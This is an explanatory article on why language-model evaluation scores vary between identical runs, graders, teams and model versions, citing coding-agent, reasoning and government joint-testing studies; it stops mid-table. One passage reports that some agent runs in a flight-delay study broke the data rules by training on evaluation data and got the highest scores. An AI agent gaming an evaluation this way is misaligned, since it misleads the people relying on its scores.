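# Why repeat an evaluation with the same prompt and the same data? Variation between runs, evaluators, data sets and model versions

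## What is repeated, and what can change between two runs?

To evaluate a language model, somebody writes a prompt, collects a set of questions or tasks, runs the model on all of them, marks the answers and averages the marks into a score. Companies use such scores to choose between models, to decide whether a rewritten prompt works better than the old one, and to check that a product still works. A second run takes more time and money, and it would teach nobody anything if the same prompt and data always produced the same score.

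The objection would hold if five conditions were all met. The model would have to be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. The software around the model would have to be identical in both runs. The person or program marking the answers would have to give the same answer the same mark every time. The test questions and the notes on what counts as a correct answer would have to stay the same. And the model itself would have to be the same, which is hard to confirm when it runs on another company's computers. The first condition fails for most models in commercial use. OpenAI's *API Overview*, for example, describes model outputs as "by their nature variable". The other four can fail without the person running the test noticing.

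### One item, from prompt to score

In an invented example, an online shop for kitchen appliances wants a model to answer its customers' emails. The staff write a one-page prompt with the returns policy and some rules about tone. They pick 200 real emails from the archive and add to each a short note on what a correct answer must contain. Each email with its note is an *item*. A *run* is one complete pass of the model over all 200 items, and it gives one score. The shop is the *evaluator*, the party that sets up and runs the test. The *grader* marks the answers, and in this example it is a second language model.

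In item 137, a customer wants a refund for a kettle they bought 34 days ago, which has stopped working. The shop refunds within 30 days and repairs faulty goods free of charge for two years. According to the note, a correct answer declines the refund and offers the repair.

The item first passes through the *harness*, the software that sends the prompts, gives the model any tools it needs, and collects and parses the answers. Even handling a plain email involves several small decisions. The harness joins the shop's prompt to the customer's message in some layout, sets a maximum length for the answer, and may or may not try again when the connection drops. If no answer arrives, it either counts the item as a failure or leaves it out of the average. The same team using the same copy of the software will normally repeat these decisions exactly. Another team will make some of them differently,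 probably without realizing there was a choice. A team may also have to change harnesses. In June 2026 OpenAI announced in its *Changelog* that it was deprecating its Evals platform, so anyone who had built tests there had to plan a move to other software.

Next the model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them, which is called *sampling*. Before the conversion, the software divides every score by a number called the *temperature*. A lower temperature makes the draw favor high-scoring tokens more strongly. The database company Neo4j gives an example with three candidate words in its glossary, *GenAI and GraphRAG*. At temperature 1 the words "spaceman", "toy" and "friend" have probabilities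 of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At 0.5 they have 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and at 2 they have 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. The temperature changes the gaps between the probabilities but keeps the words in the same order. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between any two words' probabilities, so going from 1 to 0.5 raises the ratio of "spaceman" to "toy" from about 2.7 to about 7.4.

Even at a temperature of 0.5, the second-best word comes up about 12% of the time, and an email takes a hundred or more draws. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next one, so a small early difference can spread. For example, a reply to the kettle customer that opens with a warm apology may go on to offer a refund as a goodwill gesture, while one that opens with the purchase date may go straight to the repair.

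Even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token, results are not fully deterministic, according to Pozo Ramos in *temperature*, an entry in the reference pages of the programming site Real Python. The causes lie in how providers run their models. Evaluators also often can no longer choose the temperature. Pozo Ramos reports that Anthropic's programming interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without support for custom temperatures, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

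A grader then marks the answer. It can be a program, a person or a model. A program always gives the same answer the same mark and suits answers that it can check mechanically, such as a number or code that must pass a test, but it can't judge whether an email is polite and follows a returns policy. People can, but they are slow and expensive, they get tired, and two of them may read the same note differently. A *model grader* (often called an "LLM judge" in the literature) is cheap enough to mark thousands of answers, but it is also a language model with its own prompt, sampling step and provider, so everything that can vary in the model under test can also vary in the grader.

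Suppose the reply to item 137 declines the refund, offers the repair, and adds that the customer may have store credit instead, though the note doesn't mention store credit. The grader may pass this reply in one run and fail the identical reply in another. The harness must also convert the grader's text into a mark, and a crude rule that searches for the word "pass" would wrongly record a pass for "this would pass if it had left out the credit".

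At the end, the harness averages the 200 marks. Suppose 164 replies pass, for a score of 82%. The shop then does an *unchanged repeat*, a second run in which nobody has deliberately altered anything. This time, nine items that had passed fail and five that had failed pass, so the score drops to 160 out of 200, or 80%. The *test-retest disagreement*, the share of items whose outcome changed, is 14 out of 200, or 7%. Both numbers are worth recording because the average can stay the same even when many outcomes change. If seven items had flipped in each direction, the score would have stayed at 82%, with the same 7% disagreement.

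### What a model name refers to

An evaluator who uses a provider's model requests it by name, either a pinned version or an alias. A *pinned version* is an identifier that the provider says refers to one fixed model. An *alias* is a name that the provider may point at a newer model without any change to the evaluator's code. OpenAI pointed its alias chat-latest at a new model on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Google also has "latest" aliases, and promises an email two weeks before it changes the model behind one.

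A model name with a date usually refers to a pinned version, but a name without one can be either pinned or an alias. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated release of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is pinned. Anthropic dropped the dates with its 4.6 generation, so an evaluator has to look up which rule applies.

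When a model version is pinned, the provider keeps the *weights* (the numbers that make up the trained model) constant, but the software around them can still change. That software routes requests, screens them for safety and does the sampling. Anthropic acknowledges that updates to it occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour under an unchanged identifier. Some differences are larger. In September 2026 OpenAI repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, kept both names, and advised customers who used images to run their evaluations again.

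A *silent change* is a change in what a model name returns while the name stays the same, even if the provider mentions it in its documentation. A *version change* is the announced replacement of a model by its successor. *Model drift* covers both. If the shop's test used an alias, the supposedly unchanged repeat three months later may have tested a different model.

### Luck in the answers and luck in the items

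*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of random variation in a score: *prediction noise*, which arises because the model answers the same item differently each time, and *data noise*, which arises because the evaluator happened to draw these items and not other, equally suitable ones. The shop, for example, picked 200 of the tens of thousands of messages it receives a year. A different 200 might have contained fewer awkward cases like the kettle, and the score would have been higher with no change in the model. Repeating a run on the same 200 messages reveals only the prediction noise.

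Data noise exists even when a model is deterministic. Wang shows this with a set of 100 true-or-false questions, of which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Both models would give the same answers if asked again, so every repeat would show B ahead by two. But if the questions come from a large pool of which A can answer half, A's score will typically move by about five from one draw of 100 questions to the next. B's lead could therefore easily be due to which questions were drawn, and repeating the same 100 questions cannot reveal this.

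The shop could average ten runs. That would remove most of the prediction noise and give a precise score for these 200 messages, but it wouldn't show how well the model would handle next month's messages. Whether this matters depends on what the score is for. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions the authorities publish in advance. A candidate who only has to master those questions can ignore data noise. Few evaluations are like that. The shop wants to know how the model will handle future customers' messages, and is using the 200 old ones to estimate this.

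Wang also counts prompt layout and answer extraction as sources of prediction noise. When planning a repeat, it is safer to treat these harness choices separately, because an unchanged repeat holds them fixed and their effect shows only when someone changes them.

### Words from metrology, computing and psychology

Metrology, the science of measurement, had a vocabulary for repeated measurement long before language models existed. The international vocabulary of metrology, from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines *repeatability* and *reproducibility* as precision, meaning how closely results agree with one another, under two different sets of conditions. Under the *repeatability condition of measurement*, the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location stay the same, and the measurements are made close together in time. For reproducibility,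 the locations, operators and measuring systems differ.

Results can agree across runs and still be wrong. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is highly repeatable, and so is a grader that passes every reply containing an apology.

*Repeatability/Reproducibility*, from the French institute AgroParisTech, also describes a third set of conditions between these two, called *intermediate precision*. The procedure and place stay the same, but the measurements are spread over a long time, and the operators, calibrations and equipment may change. The shop is in roughly this position when it runs its test again three months later.

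Computer scientists use the same words a little differently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) calls a result "reproduced" when a different team obtains it with the original team's materials, and "replicated" when a different team obtains it with materials developed independently. ACM used the two words the other way round until 2020, when it swapped them to match usage in other fields. So an outside team that writes its own harness and gets the shop's score has replicated the result in ACM's terms and shown its reproducibility in the metrologists'. Anyone who reports that an evaluation "reproduces" should therefore say what was held fixed and what was not, as JCGM recommends for physical measurements.

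An earlier version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* also allows results to differ within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, as long as the differences don't change the paper's main claims. By that standard, the shop's 82% and 80% count as the same result if the question was whether the model scores above 75%, but not if it was whether the model beats a rival that scored 81%.

Psychologists measure *test-retest reliability* by giving the same people the same test twice and checking how well the two sets of scores agree. The stroke-rehabilitation site Strokengine describes two well-known weaknesses of this method in *Test-retest reliability*. The test looks less reliable than it is if the thing being measured changes between the two sittings, and it can look more reliable than it is if people get better with practice. OMERACT, a group that works on outcome measures in rheumatology,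 therefore wants the retest done while the patient's condition should be stable, with other sources of variation held as constant as possible.

Language models avoid the practice problem almost entirely, because a model can answer the same question afresh any number of times if the harness starts a new conversation and carries no memory over. People, as Wang points out, cannot fully forget what they thought the first time. The stability problem remains for models. A retest measures the reliability of the test only if the same model took it both times, so the model's name must refer to the same model in both runs.

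### Which repeat answers which question

| Kind of repeat | What changes | Question it answers | Nearest established term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same team again, straight away | Nothing, deliberately | How far does the score move by itself? | Repeatability, test-retest reliability |
| Another team | The evaluator, and usually the harness | Does the score depend on who built the test? | Reproducibility |
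| Another grader, same saved answers | The grader | Does the score depend on who or what marks? | Inter-rater reliability |
| Other data | The items, or the notes on correct answers | Would the score hold on other suitable items, or once faulty ones are put right? | None; new items bring in data noise |
| A later date, same model name | Time, and whatever the provider has altered meanwhile | Does the name still return the same behaviour? | Intermediate precision |
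| A new version | The model | Does the old result carry over to the successor? | None; the object measured is a new one |

The table works only for repeats that change one thing at a time. Suppose a consultant tests the shop's prompt in the spring with a different harness, a different model grader and the latest model, and gets 74%. Nobody can tell which of the three changes produced the eight-point gap. Saved answers make it easier to separate some of these effects. If the shop has kept its 200 replies, the consultant's grader can mark them too, and any difference in the score then comes from the marking alone.

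The first row of the table is also the baseline for judging the others. If the shop's score moves by two points between unchanged runs, a second team's score of 80% against the first team's 82% is no sign that their methods differ. If the score had moved by only a tenth of a point over many unchanged runs, the two-point gap would need an explanation.

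## How much do scores move when nothing is changed, and why?

Repeating an evaluation with nothing changed can give almost the same score, or one different enough to reverse a comparison between two models. Researchers have published examples of both, and simple features of the tests explain much of the difference.

### Repeats of coding and reasoning tests

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much coding agents' scores vary between identical runs. A coding agent is a model in a harness that lets it search files, edit code and run commands over many steps. The study tested three models, each with two harnesses and two temperature settings, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests that check whether the agent has fixed each one. Each of the twelve combinations was run ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

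The score varied in every combination, with a gap of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten runs. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a single run from the average, was 0.7 to 1.8 points. For example, the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% on the simpler harness, with single runs between 28.8% and 32.4%. Someone who ran it once before and once after rewriting the prompt could have seen a gain of 3.6 points even if the rewrite had no effect.

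Setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate the variation between runs. The standard deviation rose in four of the six pairs of model and harness and stayed the same in the other two, and in three pairs it was above 1.5 points. Ten runs give a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, so the rises may be due to chance.

Scores also vary between runs outside coding. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, and ten reasoning strategies on a single model, such as asking it to think step by step or having it search through many partial solutions. Each was run 30 times on six tasks that ranged from arithmetic puzzles to writing sonnets. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, one leading strategy beat its nearest competitor in 77% of paired runs. The corresponding figure for models was 88%. Running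 each of the two strategies only once would therefore fail to put the better one ahead nearly a quarter of the time.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied a single task in much more depth. The agent received a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave late, and had to improve its predictions. The researchers scored the finished program on a million flights the agent never saw, using the AUC, which is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The original program had an AUC of 0.7148.

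In one study, six pairings of harness and model were each run 52 times with the same settings. The standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was typically 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst pairings were only 0.0095 apart. When two harnesses were compared on the same model using the average of three runs each, the weaker harness scored higher in 28% to 44% of the possible draws. Switching from GLM-5.3 Flash to the larger GLM-5.3 raised the average score by a clear 0.0091, but the smaller model still scored higher in 28% of comparisons that used one run of each.

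Nearly all the variation must have come from the agents writing different programs. With a million flights, the uncertainty in scoring a program is only about 0.0005, and retraining the same program from scratch changed its score by about 0.0002. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on flights meant for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores. The standard deviation of 0.0107 excludes these ten runs. The models ran on other companies' servers, so changes there may also have contributed to the variation.

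Some scoring systems magnify small differences. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) had five models attempt the same eight programming contests three times. They converted the results into Elo, a rating based on where each model would have placed among the human contestants. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1832 in the first run, 1503 in the second and 1483 in the third, while Kimi K2's averages stayed within 29 points of each other. A contest has only about seven problems, so one problem can change a rating a lot. DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in a top-division contest in one run and none in another, and its rating for that contest differed by 1,348 points. That difference moves its average over eight contests by almost 170 points.

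### Why some scores hardly move

*Jais 3* (Jais Team, 2026) reports much steadier scores. The team ran six Arabic-language models three times on each of its benchmarks, changing only the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. Almost 90% of the results moved by less than a point. Most of the exceptions were on small benchmarks. On AA-LCR-Ar, which has 100 questions about very long documents, the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2 for one model. On benchmarks with thousands of questions, it averaged 0.2 points or less.

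The number of items accounts for much of this. Suppose a model passes an item with probability p. The variance of that result is p(1 − p), which is zero if the model always passes or always fails and peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. If the N items in a run pass or fail independently, the variance of the score is the average of p(1 − p) over the items, divided by N. The standard deviation is the square root of that, so it cannot exceed 0.5/√N, which is 5 points for 100 items and 0.4 points for 14,455. Quadrupling the number of items halves the prediction noise.

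The next table compares this limit with the observed values. The SWE-bench Verified values come from Bjarnason and colleagues. The others are averages over the Jais models, and the item counts include the faulty questions that the Jais Team later removed.

| Benchmark | Items | Highest possible standard deviation (points) | Observed standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR-Ar, questions on long documents | 100 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
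| AraDiCE-Culture, questions on Arab culture | 180 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| IFEval-Ar, following instructions | 404 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding agents | 500 | 2.2 | 0.7 to 1.8, median 1.5 |
| ArabicMMLU, exam questions | 14,455 | 0.4 | 0.2 or less |

The culture questions and the instruction test show about a third of the maximum possible noise, while the long documents and the typical coding agent show about two thirds. The Jais values are rough because they come from three runs per model, but they suggest that coding agents are noisier than one would expect from the number of items alone.

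How much a score moves depends partly on the benchmark's difficulty. All the noise comes from items that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and an item with a 50% chance of being passed contributes about 25 times as much variance as one with a 99% chance. A benchmark that is far too easy or far too hard for a model therefore gives a steady score. The noisiest benchmarks are those at the edge of what a model can do, which are also the ones people most want to use to compare models.

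The same formula lets us estimate the noise in a score from the test-retest disagreement. An item changes its outcome between two runs with probability 2p(1 − p), so dividing the disagreement by 2N gives an estimate of the variance of the score. The online shop in the earlier example found a disagreement of 7% on 200 emails. That implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 points for one score and 1.9 points for the difference between two scores, so its drop from 82% to 80% was within the ordinary variation between runs.

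Task length matters because small risks of failure add up over many steps. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on office work in real business software, and most of their tasks took over 100 steps. They point out that an agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 12 checkpoints passes all 12 only 54% of the time. By the same arithmetic, an agent with a 99.5% chance of getting each step right has about a 50% chance of completing a 138-step task. Pass/fail results vary most between runs when the chance of success is near 50%.

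This arithmetic treats the steps as independent, but in practice they are not. In one task, an agent registered a customer as a person instead of a company and lost 10 of the 33 available points through that one mistake. But scores varied a lot when the tasks were repeated. Across four models, the best of three attempts earned roughly 8 points more than a single attempt, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. The noise shrinks again if tasks are so long that agents nearly always fail. No model fully completed more than 4% of these tasks, so the score without partial credit could hardly change between runs.

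Individual answers can also be unstable while the score barely changes. When Potatmitis and colleagues broke down the variation in single-item results, differences between whole runs accounted for only about 1%. About a quarter of the variation remained after they allowed for the benchmark, the system, the item, and the tendency of some systems to do better on particular items. Most of that remainder presumably comes from the same system doing well on an item in one run and badly in the next. These changes largely cancel out in the average over a run. They also tried to reduce the variation. Better prompts and better parsing of the answers raised the average score but did not change the variation, whereas model size and grading quality did affect it.

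The formula above assumes that results are independent, which is not always true. If a server is overloaded during one run, many attempts may time out together, and the score will drop by more than independent failures would explain. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek tested a model that treats each attempt as a coin toss, with odds that depend on the agent's ability and the difficulty of the task. Results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, an agent benchmark, varied more than this model predicted. A version in which the odds themselves vary fitted markedly better. The order of the agents was almost the same under both models (the rank correlation was at least 0.995), so the difference matters mainly for close comparisons, where the simpler model's error bars would be too narrow.

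### From a rounding error to a failed task

At ordinary temperatures, each token is drawn at random, which makes two attempts at the same task differ almost immediately. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of attempts token by token. For DeepSWE-preview at a temperature of 1, the median position of the first difference was the fifth token. At a temperature of zero, the software makes no random draw, but the attempts still diverged, at a median of the 56th token, because of the way computers add numbers.

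Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a machine keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A language model's token scores come from very long sums like these, which the software splits among many processing units working in parallel.

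This affects repeats because the order of the sums can change from one run to the next. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the software may split up the sums differently for a batch of five than for a batch of fifty. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so a customer can send the same request twice and get slightly different token scores. Bjarnason and colleagues cite 2025 experiments on these effects by Yuan and colleagues and by Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab. Those experiments also showed that the hardware matters.

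Scores can also vary when researchers run the model on their own machines. Two of the three models in the SWE-bench experiment ran on graphics processors that the researchers controlled, and their scores still varied.

These rounding errors usually have no effect, because the top-scoring token is far ahead of the rest. Occasionally two tokens are almost tied, and a tiny error determines which one is picked. The attempts then diverge, as they would if the token had been drawn at random.

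Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured how much the wording of replies changes between runs. Nicholson sent each prompt 20 or 30 times at temperature zero and counted the distinct replies. Distinct replies made up 24% of the total from GPT-4o mini, which ran on OpenAI's servers, and 9% from a small Llama model, which ran on one local machine and handled one request at a time. A perfectly repeatable model would have scored 3% to 5%, because it would give one distinct reply in 20 or 30. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the server, because the two models differ in more than where they ran. A change in wording also doesn't always change the score.

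A short answer will often reach the same conclusion even if one word changes. An agent has many more chances to reach a different result, because its words become commands and the output of those commands becomes part of its input. Bjarnason and colleagues describe a task in which Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. Two attempts at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code".

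In the first attempt, the model searched only one file, without first checking that it was the right one. It was, but the model put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second attempt, the model searched a whole directory, looked at the code more carefully and solved the task. The case shows how a small difference can grow, but it does not prove that the 94th token decided the outcome, since rounding could have made the attempts diverge again at any later point.

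Potatmitis and colleagues also found as much variation at temperature zero as at 0.7, and in some cases more. They conclude that token sampling is not the main source of the instability, but the experiment shows only that scores can vary this much without sampling. At a temperature of 0.7, sampling may still cause most of the variation. Once two attempts diverge, it may matter little whether sampling or a rounding error caused it.

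### Would a fixed seed solve the problem?

An evaluator could try to remove the randomness. Fixing the seed makes the software repeat the same draws in every run. He's work at Thinking Machines Lab deals with rounding through *batch-invariant* computation, which does the sums for each request in the same order however many other requests share the batch. This is slower, because the fastest way to split up the work depends on the batch size. Customers of a hosted model usually don't have these options. According to Potatmitis and colleagues, most providers' programming interfaces either offer no control over the seed or don't preserve repeatability when the infrastructure changes.

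Where runs are repeatable, a developer can replay a failure to look for its cause. If two runs differ, the developer knows that something in the model or the software has changed.

Fixing the random draws makes a score repeatable but not more accurate. The ten runs of DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4%, with a low of 28.8%. An evaluator who happened to fix the draws behind the lowest run would get 28.8% every time and see no sign that the agent usually scores higher. Ten identical results obtained this way contain no more information about the average than one does.

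Using the same seed for two different prompts doesn't remove chance from the comparison either. Changing a word in the prompt changes the probabilities, so the same random numbers then pick different tokens, and after a few tokens the two outputs have little in common. Chance affects even a product that runs with a fixed seed, because the kitchen shop's customers ask for the same refund in many different wordings, and each wording amounts to a new draw.

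Setting the temperature to zero to make results repeatable can also change what the evaluation measures. On the simpler harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at zero, a difference far larger than the noise. Testing only at zero would have measured a much worse agent than the one people use. Temperature made no clear difference for Devstral-2 (63.5% at its recommended setting and 63.8% at zero), so evaluators can't apply the same correction to every model.

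### Measuring consistency itself

Averaging several runs gives a better estimate of the expected score, but the average doesn't show whether the failures fall on the same items each time. Suppose two models both average 90%. The first always solves the same 90% of the items and never solves the rest. The second has a 90% chance of solving each item. Users can learn which items not to give the first model, but any answer from the second could be wrong.

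Two measures separate these cases. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. The first of the two models above scores 90% on both pass@8 and pass^8. The second, which solves each item 90% of the time, scores nearly 100% on pass@8 but only 43% on pass^8, because 0.9^8 = 0.43.

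Real agents fall between these extremes. DeepSWE-preview, on the more elaborate harness, solved 34.4% of the SWE-bench tasks on an average attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues put its pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) at 52.9% and its pass^5 (success in all five) at 15.5%. If every task had had the same 34.4% chance, those figures would have been 88% and 0.5%, so the agent was consistent on many tasks. Five attempts would still include both successes and failures on 37% of the tasks. For the stronger Devstral-2 on the simpler harness, that share was 27%.

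Evaluators don't know p and have to estimate it from n attempts, of which c succeeded. Raising c/n to the power k would overstate the consistency on average. The usual method instead calculates the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes, which is C(c, k)/C(n, k). If a model succeeds in five of six attempts, there are 15 ways to choose four of them, and five of those leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power gives 48%.

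The right measure depends on how people will use the model. A high pass@k is useful if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. In the flight-delay study, keeping the best of three attempts raised the typical score by 0.0081, almost as much as switching to the larger model. But Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka first had to discard the attempts that broke the rules, because choosing by score alone would have favored them. The kitchen shop sends each customer one answer, with nobody choosing between replies, so if eight customers ask the same question, pass^8 is the chance that all eight get a correct answer.

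*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this kind of consistency. Researchers from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google published it in November 2026. It has 544 simple prompts, over half of them with images. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers sampled six answers to every prompt from each of 18 models. On their main measure, family pass^4, a model passes a family only if it gets all 16 attempts right, four for each prompt.

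The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4. Each of the five solved every family at least once in 16 attempts. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. If a model had a 97% chance of success on each attempt, independently of the others, it would get all 16 right for only 61% of families. The best models' 85.8% is much higher, which means that their failures cluster in certain families. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers were on tasks that test visual perception.

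Family pass^4 reflects differences between the variants as well as variation between unchanged repeats. A model that always solves three of the variants and always fails the fourth would be perfectly repeatable and still fail the family. Kelly and colleagues also kept an original prompt only if at least one model in a test panel had failed it at least once in four attempts, and they selected the variants in a similar way. Failures are therefore probably rarer on simple tasks in general than on these. However, 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so they did not pick the prompts for those models' mistakes.

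Four people answered each original prompt, and 90.8% of their answers were correct, which is lower than the best models' single-attempt scores on the full set. Each person answered a given prompt only once, so there is no human pass^4 to compare with the models'.

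## Do different teams running the same test get the same score?

In every repeat described so far, one team reran the same harness. If that harness cuts off long answers or misreads correct ones, it does so in every run, and the scores will still be consistent. A second team that builds its own version of the test can expose such faults. But that team will also choose its own prompts and settings, so its score may differ even if neither team made a mistake.

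### Three institutes test Llama 3.1

In October and November 2024, the government AI safety institutes (AISIs) of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks, as a pilot for a new international network of such institutes. Their aim was to compare their methods, so it hardly matters that the model is long outdated or that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy even in 2024 to distinguish between good models.

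One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the US, UK and Singapore teams all put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight. The US scored 96.4%, the UK 94.8% and Singapore 89.9%. The teams then exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the different scores to how their software extracted the final answer and how long an output it allowed. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

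The token limit and the answer parser can each cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. A model that reasons step by step gives its answer at the end, so a low token limit can cut it off before it answers. A parser written to match "1200" may not match "$1,200".

The standard GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, so the correction changed the marks of about 83 answers. If Singapore had run its test again, the same software would have made the same errors and the score would have stayed near 90%. The standard error would not have revealed these errors either, because it covers only random variation. For a score of 89.9%, the standard error is 0.8 points, and the corrected score is more than seven standard errors away.

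The remaining gap of 1.6 points between the UK and US scores is about twice its standard error, so it is borderline statistically significant. The UK used different worked examples, which may have made a small difference.

The two percentages alone would have shown only that something differed. Exchanging logs helped because, as with the shop's saved replies, another team's software can mark the same answers again. Answers that break off in the middle of a calculation also suggest that the token limit is too low.

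The teams also disagreed on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages, including some questions that the passages don't answer. They reported an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (here, the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer) and recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the model gives). Extra words therefore lower the score of a correct answer. If the correct answer is "Paris", the reply "Paris" scores 1, but "She moved to Paris in 1921" scores 0.29, because its precision is only 1/6 even though its recall is 1.

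| Team | Worked examples in the prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed, tuned for this benchmark | 82.7 |

Singapore's first GSM8K score was wrong and needed correcting, but none of the SQuAD scores is wrong. The UK measured how well the model does with a plain request, while the US came closer to measuring the best it can do. The kitchen shop would want something like the US figure if it planned to spend a week on its prompt, and otherwise something like the UK figure. The three teams kept all their SQuAD scores and reported the spread.

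The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), has since applied this distinction in its first joint guidance. *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators who compare results always use the same scoring rules and graders. How strictly they should standardize prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. If they tune a prompt, they should do so on different items from the ones they report, because a prompt adjusted to suit particular questions will look better than it is.

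### What the later joint exercises added

In the network's second exercise, in February 2025, eight countries and the EU tested the safeguards of two open models in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Singapore ran the models in all ten. Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings but slightly different computing environments, which is a cleaner design than the pilot's. The results for the other eight languages come from a single team's run. The participants concluded that future exercises should include several runs in every language.

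Translation and national law also made the tests differ between teams. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a more neutral word for "copy", which affected the response. Canada's team judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law. T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had been out of copyright there since 2016, so asking a model to reproduce the poem no longer tested whether the model respects copyright.

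The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. In its cybersecurity part, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models, called E and F, on 119 hacking puzzles from the benchmarks Cybench and Intercode. They first agreed on a baseline of temperature 0.7, ten attempts per task and at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each team then varied different settings, one at a time. Agreeing on a baseline first makes differences between the teams' scores much easier to interpret than in 2024, when the teams chose their settings separately and had to work backwards from the results.

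Most of the changes had little effect on the success rate. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that rewording the agent's prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect. When the models lost their Python tool, for example, they ran Python from the command line instead. On Intercode, this workaround increased token use about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F.

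Temperature affected only Model E, whose average score on Intercode fell by 39% between temperatures of 0.55 and 1.15. The likely reason is a difference in which tokens the models could draw, which nobody was testing. Model F drew only from the 64 most likely tokens and left out the least likely of those. Model E could draw any token, so a high temperature exposed it to many more bad choices. Another team could have used the same temperatures with a different cut-off and found no effect. The shorter account in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* names Model F as the sensitive one instead of Model E, so the full report is the better source for this finding.

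Raising the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, but this may no longer hold for newer models. In summer 2026 UK AISI reported that raising the limits on agents' computation changes how capable they appear and how hard a task they can solve. Two teams using different limits might have got the same score in 2025 but would get different scores now.

Seah and colleagues also found faults in the test environments. A keyword search found signs of them in 13% of Model E's failed attempts on Intercode and 40% of Model F's. The faults did not necessarily cause all of these failures, since a more capable model could often have found a way around them, but in some cases the cause was clear. One task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of this. In another, the agent had to download a file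 that its virtual machine could not reach, although the researchers could open it in an ordinary web browser. Both models failed all ten attempts, so the task looked perfectly repeatable from its scores alone.

### Prompts, harnesses and providers

Most teams never coordinate their settings. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many public benchmarks, shows in *Why benchmarking is hard* how much those settings differ even on a simple test. GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each. The questions are fixed, so a team only has to write a few lines of instructions and choose the sampling settings, but four popular evaluation libraries all do this differently.

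| Library | System message (standing instructions before the question) | Request for the answer | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
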